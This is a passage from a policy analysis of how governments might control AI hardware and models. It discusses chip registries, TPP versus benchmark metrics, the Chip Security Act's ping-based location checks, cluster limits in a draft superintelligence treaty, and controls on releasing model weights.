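- **Model size.** A 27-billion-weight model has at least 270 times as many weights as today's largest programmable in-memory chips can hold. A phone-sized chip that held billions of weights for about the price of ordinary memory would be a real change.
- **Cost per token.** Independent tests would have to compare whole devices running the same model, since ratings for arrays say little about this.
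- **Scattered training.** Models trained over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, still use far less computation than the largest training runs. If that gap closed, large training runs would no longer be easy to see.
- **Open weights.** If leading developers stopped publishing strong models, better edge chips would have much less to run.

### Reports from factories and memory makers

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips. Heim proposed a list of everyone holding more than 5,000 of them. At the time, he thought fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering over 1,000 chips for months of training. Registries like these work because there are few buyers and the chips are expensive.

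Regulators could track edge chips better through the factories that make them than through the buyers. BIS already collects some information about chips made on advanced processes, and it could extend this to chips made on planar processes. But mature factories also make the chips in cars, washing machines and medical equipment, so a broad rule would produce many useless reports. Small designers would pay for the paperwork, and factories in China would not take part.

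A narrower rule could cover only chips that each store at least a billion weights. At MEGATRON's density, a billion weights would take up about 660 square millimetres. No current analog product comes close to that capacity, so the rule would impose almost no burden now and would give some warning if the technology improved. Reports from memory makers would be less useful, because phone memory has so many ordinary buyers.

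### Performance measures for any kind of chip

Kashif and colleagues object that regulators count the wrong operations. In export controls, this would be fairly easy to fix. BIS could remove the word "digital" from "digital processing units", or state that a MAC counts however the chip performs it. Either change would settle the status of analog and photonic chips before anyone sells a powerful one.

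Officials could instead rate chips by how fast they run a standard model. This would catch hardware like the HC1, whose TPP understates its speed. But the result would depend on the software and on which model officials chose, and a company could release slow software for the test and a faster version later. Officials can check TPP from a datasheet, which is a good reason to keep it and perhaps add memory speed as a second figure.

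Neither change would bring phones under control, and probably neither should. A limit low enough to cover an 80-TOPS laptop chip would require licences for much of the consumer electronics trade.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require American officials to ensure that exporters can verify where advanced AI chips are. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months, and argues that BIS cannot keep up.

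The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several permitted methods, including on-site audits, certification by American companies, and location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can only lengthen this delay, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine near Singapore answer in its place.

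In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him that chip tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing. He also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

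Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose a single method, which could be "periodic" audits. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips, so Rehman wants surprise visits, as in nuclear inspections. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

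The bill is now close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed. Congress had not released the final text by the next day. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Nvidia had already said on 30 November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

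The Act concerns advanced AI chips, and its methods would work badly on small devices. A phone on a mobile network often takes 30 milliseconds or more to reach a server, so a ping could rule out only places more than 3,000 kilometres away. If 1% of 12 million devices were switched off on a given day, officials would have to account for 120,000 missing chips. The checks would also reveal the movements of the people carrying the devices. An extra dollar hardly matters on a GPU that sells for tens of thousands, but adding a dollar to every new phone would cost more than a billion dollars a year.

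### Limits on the size of a cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft sets a much lower limit than any present law. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as one with a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Those are the totals for 16 H100s, or two ordinary GPU servers.

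Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners network them to work on the same task. The last condition could cover a scattered pool like Petals, but would not cover 12 million homes that each run their own copy of a model.

Edge hardware would reach the memory limit long before the computing limit. It would take 159 EN100 cards in one building to exceed the computing (TPP) limit, but only 41 to exceed the memory limit, and those 41 would draw about 340 watts. Eleven laptops with 128 gigabytes each would also exceed the memory limit if inspectors counted laptop processors as AI chips and their shared memory as accelerator memory. An ordinary office could then need international supervision, so a treaty like this would have to define "AI chip" carefully.

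Supporters can reply that the limit is deliberately low because algorithms keep improving and a small cluster may eventually be enough to train something dangerous. But satellites cannot pick out two servers, let alone 41 cards, so enforcement would depend on records of who bought the chips. Tracking purchases is feasible for H100s but much harder for laptops.

### Controlling the model instead

Sastry and colleagues rate trained models on the same four properties as chips. They find that models are hard to detect and measure, but that production is concentrated because few organisations can make the best ones. Governments therefore have the most control over a model before its developer publishes the weights.

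Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on the computing available for training, rules about who can send a model which queries and how many, and identity checks for cloud customers, which would make any one measure harder to get around. But the query rules and identity checks only work for models on somebody's server, so a person running an open-weight model at home avoids both. American Action Forum reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, and those restrictions have the same limitation.

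Decisions about whether to release model weights would have a wider effect. A developer could test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable or similar abilities were already public. This would not burden phone buyers or require tracking their devices. But withholding weights has drawbacks, because open weights let researchers examine models, let companies keep their data private, and stop a few firms from controlling access. A country acting alone would also achieve little if developers elsewhere kept publishing similarly capable models.

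Safeguards inside the model help against casual misuse, but people who have the weights can usually train them away. Device makers could add checks to their own software, such as refusing to load certain files, but owners who control their machines could get around those too.

Heim treated compute governance as temporary for this reason. He expected hardware and algorithms to improve until people could train powerful models without rare equipment, and thought controls might gain a decade or more. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw defence as the long-term answer, with governments and large companies using stronger AI to protect against the weaker systems that others have. For hacking, that could mean finding and fixing software flaws before open-weight models catch up. Defenders currently have a few months to do this.
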